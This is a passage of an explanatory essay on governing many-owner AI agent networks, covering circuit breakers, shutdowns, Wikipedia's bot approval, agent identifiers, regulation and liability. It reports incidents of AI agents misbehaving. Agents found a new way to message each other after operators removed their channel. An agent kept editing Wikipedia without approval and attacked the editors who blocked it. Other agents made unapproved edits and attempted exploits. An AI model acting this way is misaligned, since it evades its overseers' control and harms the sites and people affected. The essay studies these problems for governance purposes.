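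Falling markets are volatile anyway, so some of that pattern would probably appear without a breaker. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020, which contradicts the magnet effect. But three of those halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. The exchanges also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work.

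China's experience is the clearest warning about market-wide circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced one with a threshold of 5 per cent. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Separate limits can also reinforce one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds that, in a small group of Chinese shares, the pull of individual price ceilings grew six-fold, on one measure, when the index was within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt.

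A higher threshold doesn't guarantee that halts will be rare. South Korea's circuit breaker trips when the KOSPI falls 8 per cent, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the halt on 26 June as the fifth of the year. By 29 July there had been eight, according to The Korea Times, including halts on two consecutive days. A pause gives investors time to think, but it can't change their view of oil prices or chipmakers. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a milder measure, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts only program trading. A similar measure could slow agents without restricting people.

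The threshold therefore needs to be well outside normal fluctuations. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a halt based on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. A known limit on a local grid could create the same effect. If household agents learn that car charging stops when a transformer reaches 90 per cent of capacity, each has a reason to start charging before the others. The operator could reduce that incentive by guaranteeing that every car will be charged by morning.

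### Why is it harder to stop a network?

An owner can usually stop one agent by ending its programs and cancelling its passwords and payment card. The other agents carry on, and a person can finish its work. When many agents stop at once, they may leave thousands of jobs half done. Suppose a travel company's agents start 600 bookings an hour and each takes ten minutes. About 100 are unfinished at any moment, and some of those customers have a flight but no hotel. The company can avoid this by refusing new bookings and letting the current ones finish, but harmful agents would then have another ten minutes to act.

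During the trading halts of March 2020, options markets cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts began. The Chicago futures exchange triggered its halts manually, about a minute late each time, and let the roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps stand. Someone who had bought an option and a future to offset each other could have been left with only the future.

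A shutdown can also overload whatever is still running. For example, four companies might each run agents that together answer 250 requests a second and can handle 300. If one company switches its agents off, the other three receive about 333 requests a second each. If one of those then fails, the last two receive 500 each. Restarting all the agents at once is also dangerous, as with the air conditioners that came back on together, so operators need to restart them in small groups.

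Removing one channel may not stop agents from communicating. During the July incident, OpenAI rebuilt the server its agents were using to exchange messages, but the agents soon found another way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the response eventually included stopping test runs, quarantining a model and delaying other training.

Exchanges rehearse trading halts several times a year. In 2019, while preparing to test reopening after a full-day closure, the main exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways. They agreed on a common procedure the following March. The operator of an agent platform could rehearse a shutdown on a copy of its network, using some computing and staff time. The operator would learn which jobs a shutdown leaves unfinished, but not how agents belonging to other owners would respond.

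## Who can govern agents that belong to many owners?

Reid and colleagues describe three tiers of agents, based on who can govern them: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept the same rules, or nobody is in charge. A company's tier depends on where it uses its agents, not on how capable they are.

For each tier, Reid and colleagues ask whether people can still trace an outcome to the agent and person behind it, control each agent's permissions, watch the agents and step in, and test the system as a whole. All four become harder when the owners share fewer rules.

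### When one organisation governs every agent

Reid and colleagues give an example of how two agents can fail together even though neither passes on anything false. A contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot's message to the booking agent leaves out the departure city and ticket type, so the booking agent treats the traveller as an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

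The company can fix this by itself. It can make the chatbot fill in a form, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a box is empty. It can also give each agent its own identity, log every handover, and limit an agent that takes on part of a job to the permissions it needs for that part. When it shuts down an agent that has started others, it can shut those down too.

The company has the authority to govern the agents but may not know enough to do so. Testing the whole system is expensive because the same starting point can lead to different results. Risk assessors have to approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Reid and colleagues say many projects never get past the trial stage for this reason. Companies also tend to keep their failures private, so others can't learn from them.

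### When several organisations accept the same rules

In another of their examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects the company's records. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. The company can't simply cancel the deal, because the seller is a separate firm and may already have set the servers aside. The company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

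The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check the limit again just before committing. Other controls belong to the marketplace, which can offer a cooling-off period, define terms such as "delivery", have each company sign a log of its own agents' actions, and make members test their agents together.

However, a marketplace's rules may not protect outsiders. Sellers earn more when their agents keep prices high, so few would volunteer to have those agents monitored for collusion. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared agreement should require monitoring. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also gain from high prices, in which case customers need a regulator to step in.

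### When nobody is in charge

A purchasing agent on the open internet may have to decide whether to trust a seller it has never dealt with. The seller may have excellent ratings that its own agent wrote under dozens of names. Security researchers call this use of false identities a Sybil attack.

An owner can reduce the danger by giving its agent few tools and a hard spending limit, and by having it treat all outside input as untrustworthy, but these restrictions make the agent less useful. An owner who wants the agent to do more has to rely on shared infrastructure, such as a register that links each identity to a verified person, so that 50 ratings from one person count as one.

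Companies can join such schemes, and standards bodies and governments can help set them up, but nobody can make every owner take part. Nobody can order a halt across all platforms either, and Reid and colleagues consider it unclear whether a company that triggered one would have any legal protection.

Payment networks can bring some order to this tier. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. The merchant and the banks have all agreed to the network's rules, so during the payment the agents are in effect back in a system with someone in charge.

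### How Wikipedia approves its bots

Wikipedia has governed software agents with many owners for more than 20 years. Most of these bots are simple programs that repair links, remove vandalism or update notices. Bots made about 15 per cent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) explains how English Wikipedia approves bots. A bot's owner asks the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of programmers and other editors, for permission to run the bot on one well-defined task. Any editor can raise a concern, and the owner must respond, even after approval. The group can withdraw permission from an owner who ignores complaints. Any of about 1,250 administrators can also temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task.

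In February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, asked to use a bot called Addbot for a very large job: deleting the hidden lists that linked articles to their versions in other languages. Dozens of bots kept these lists up to date, but a new central database, Wikidata, had made the lists unnecessary. The group approved the task within two days. Shoreland also got permission from other language editions and created a public page that showed where the bot would run.

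Over 20 days in March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. No one raised major objections, but anyone who saw only the count might think the bots had been in conflict.

### Did the bots really fight?

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, had interpreted similar numbers as conflict. They studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with an average of 3 for people. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this probably happened because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

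"Even Good Bots Fight" acknowledges that bots on Wikipedia edit far more than people do, and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits. Most of the disagreement between bots concerned links between language editions, and the paper suggests that it ended when those links moved to Wikidata in 2013.

Geiger and Halfaker looked at what the bots were doing and found that much of the apparent fighting began with people renaming articles. Suppose page A redirects readers to an article at B, and an editor moves the article to C. A bot then points A straight to C. If another editor moves the article back to B, a second bot points A at B again. Wikipedia's records show the second bot reverting the first, although both have done their job. This happened with the article on relations between Japan and the United States, when editors changed their minds about the spaces around a dash in its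 title.

Repairs to redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8 per cent of Wikipedia bots' reverts of one another in articles. On English Wikipedia, the other bot did not respond to 93.2 per cent of such reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 per cent, and at most 4 per cent, were real conflict.

Designers can learn more from the real conflicts than from the percentages. The bot Mathbot wrote certain links in a long form that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten. They kept undoing each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012 because nobody noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT kept restoring. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, although their owners agreed about what should happen. CyberBot II's owner quickly switched it off when editors complained.

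The approval process had checked each bot's task but not how two approved bots would interact. Wikipedia could repair the damage because every bot had a known owner who had to answer complaints, and anyone can restore an earlier version of a page.

The re-analysis has weaknesses. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, and Halfaker still did. They classified the reverts mainly by the short summaries that bots attach to their edits, even though CyberBot II's summaries described its deletions as rescued sources. Their account is still more convincing than the earlier one because they traced individual cases and checked samples of the edits themselves.

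### Agents that never asked for approval

The approval process works only if owners apply. In March 2026, a language-model agent called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles without approval. Its owner was Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Editors blocked the agent, which then published blog posts criticising them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it also filed a complaint about their conduct. One editor had tried a "killswitch" meant to stop agents that use Claude, according to Gizmodo.

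Wikipedia's editors also voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of AI to write articles. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* says that TomWikiAssist was not the reason and notes doubts about whether editors can enforce the rule. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reports that in June Jimmy Wales still considered AI's tendency to make things up "very, very bad".

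In October the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found unapproved edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. The edits were on pages that general readers don't see, and the foundation found no evidence that its systems or data had been compromised. But it had to investigate for itself, and it could not say for certain who operated the agents.

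### Would identifiers and registries help?

With a reliable agent identifier, the foundation would have known whose agents they were. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests a universal system of identifiers, similar to the IP addresses that identify computers on the internet.

In such a system, a trusted issuer links each agent to a person or company through a digital credential that other software can verify. A registry lists the agents, and the issuer can withdraw a credential after misuse. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer does. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which made secure website connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. An agent registry would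 have to establish who is behind each agent, which is harder to automate.

Persistent identifiers conflict directly with privacy. If a family's agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine what it asked a pharmacy, a lender and an electricity supplier. But letting the agent take a new identifier for every deal would let its owner go back to writing 50 favourable ratings.

One compromise is to give each person a single root credential and derive a different identifier from it for each site. A site could then tell that two agents have the same owner, but two sites couldn't match their records by identifier alone. The issuer of the root credential would still have to check something like an official document or a bank card, which would exclude people who have neither.

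A registry also gives power to whoever runs it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a directory of bots and agents for some of its business customers in July 2026. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) also announced that from 15 September the company's default settings for new domains would block agents on pages with advertisements but still admit search crawlers. Website owners may want this, and they can change the settings. But a start-up's shopping agent could lose access to many shops because one company put it in the wrong category. If a government ran the registry, officials could use it to exclude their critics.

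These objections are strongest for agents that only read. Wikipedia lets anyone read it anonymously but expects a bot that edits to have a known owner. Other sites could also allow anonymous reading but require a known owner for agents that spend money or change records.

An owner can also leave out an agent's identifier. A site can refuse an agent without a credential only if it can tell the agent from a person. Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly pass the puzzles sites use to distinguish them from people.

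### Incident reports and joint tests

Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already made the news. Reid and colleagues want companies to also share the failures they find internally, because an error in one company's agent may cause damage in another's. Companies have reasons not to, since a report can hurt their reputation or reveal a weakness to attackers. Confidential reporting would reduce both problems but make it harder for outsiders to check whether anyone had acted on the reports.

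Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories. They proposed neutral test environments, with help from bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. The essay on Schneier's website calls for developers to publish the results of such tests, much as they already publish a description of each new model.

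Ten models can form 45 pairs, and each pair may behave differently with new instructions or after an update. But nearly all the widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so testing the three pairs these form would be a useful start. The results would need regular updates because the conditions agents work in can change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others, then six months later competes with dozens for the same reservations.

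### Binding rules

The EU AI Act is binding, but it mostly regulates one model or system at a time. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

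The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than finance does, as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. So this part of the law would not cover ten thousand household agents running on small models, even though together they could black out a town.

Another part of the Act requires risk management and human oversight for each "high-risk" system, a category that includes systems that help decide who gets welfare benefits. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare. In the invented case of Sam, every office's agent might meet the requirements while the "high risk" label still passed from one office to the next.

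The Act also requires systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. That duty protects people, so it doesn't cover an agent that deals only with another agent.

The EU's rules for financial markets, MiFID II, go further. They require trading firms to have controls that keep their algorithms from contributing to a disorderly market. Exchanges must provide a way to test algorithms and must be able to halt trading. They must also be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm produced each order and who was responsible. These rules come close to the identifiers and joint tests that others propose for agents in general. They work because every order passes through a regulated exchange, which has no equivalent on the open internet.

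Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under this law, two electronic agents can make a binding contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The company whose agent overspent on servers might therefore have to pay. The law determines whether the two parties have a deal, but it doesn't help anyone outside the deal.

### Voluntary standards

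The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, addresses the problem more directly than the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict between them. Developers that sign therefore have to consider how their models interact with other systems. But each developer assesses its own model, and the code does not oblige competitors to test theirs together.

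Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, make people accountable for them, use technical controls and inform users. Reid and colleagues draw on it to give more specific advice, such as to map which data will cross a company's boundaries. The framework can help a company govern its own side of a deal, but it gives nobody authority over another party's agent.

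The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support secure agents that can work across different systems, including through research on agent identity. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Common standards could make each risky interaction between agents safer, but they would also make it easier for agents to deal with one another, which could increase the number of such interactions.

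### Who is liable when several agents cause harm?

Liability is simplest when one organisation runs all the agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same principle applies when an organisation runs many agents. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Ownership of the agents is unlikely to be in dispute, though other questions in the case may be difficult.

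The household energy agents are a much harder case. Suppose that 10,000 of them start charging cars at midnight and add 70 megawatts of demand to a network that can carry only 50 more. The network fails, and a shop without an agent loses a freezer full of food. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Without any one family's car, demand would still have risen by 69.993 megawatts, so each family can correctly say that the network would have failed anyway.

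The shop could sue the agents' makers instead. If one company made all 10,000 agents, it could have foreseen that they would start together, and the shop would have a strong case. If 50 companies made 200 each, removing any one company's agents would still leave 68.6 megawatts. American courts have sometimes held several polluters liable together for damage that nobody could divide among them, and a judge might extend that reasoning to agents. The makers could reply that they had never heard of one another, and that the electricity supplier caused the rush by cutting its price at midnight.

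A new EU directive on product liability may make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

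However, the directive protects individuals and their private property, so it would not cover the shop's stock. It also does not cover purely financial losses, such as a higher electricity bill caused by colluding agents. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Making agents legal persons, as some people suggest, would do little to help victims. An agent without money can't pay someone back for a freezer of lost food, and its owner could avoid liability by blaming the agent.

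Legislators could avoid much of the argument about causes by assigning duties in advance, as financial law does. They could require every maker to stagger its agents' charging times, and the grid operator to check that they do. A maker that ignored the rule could then face a penalty even if nobody could prove that its 200 cars caused the blackout.
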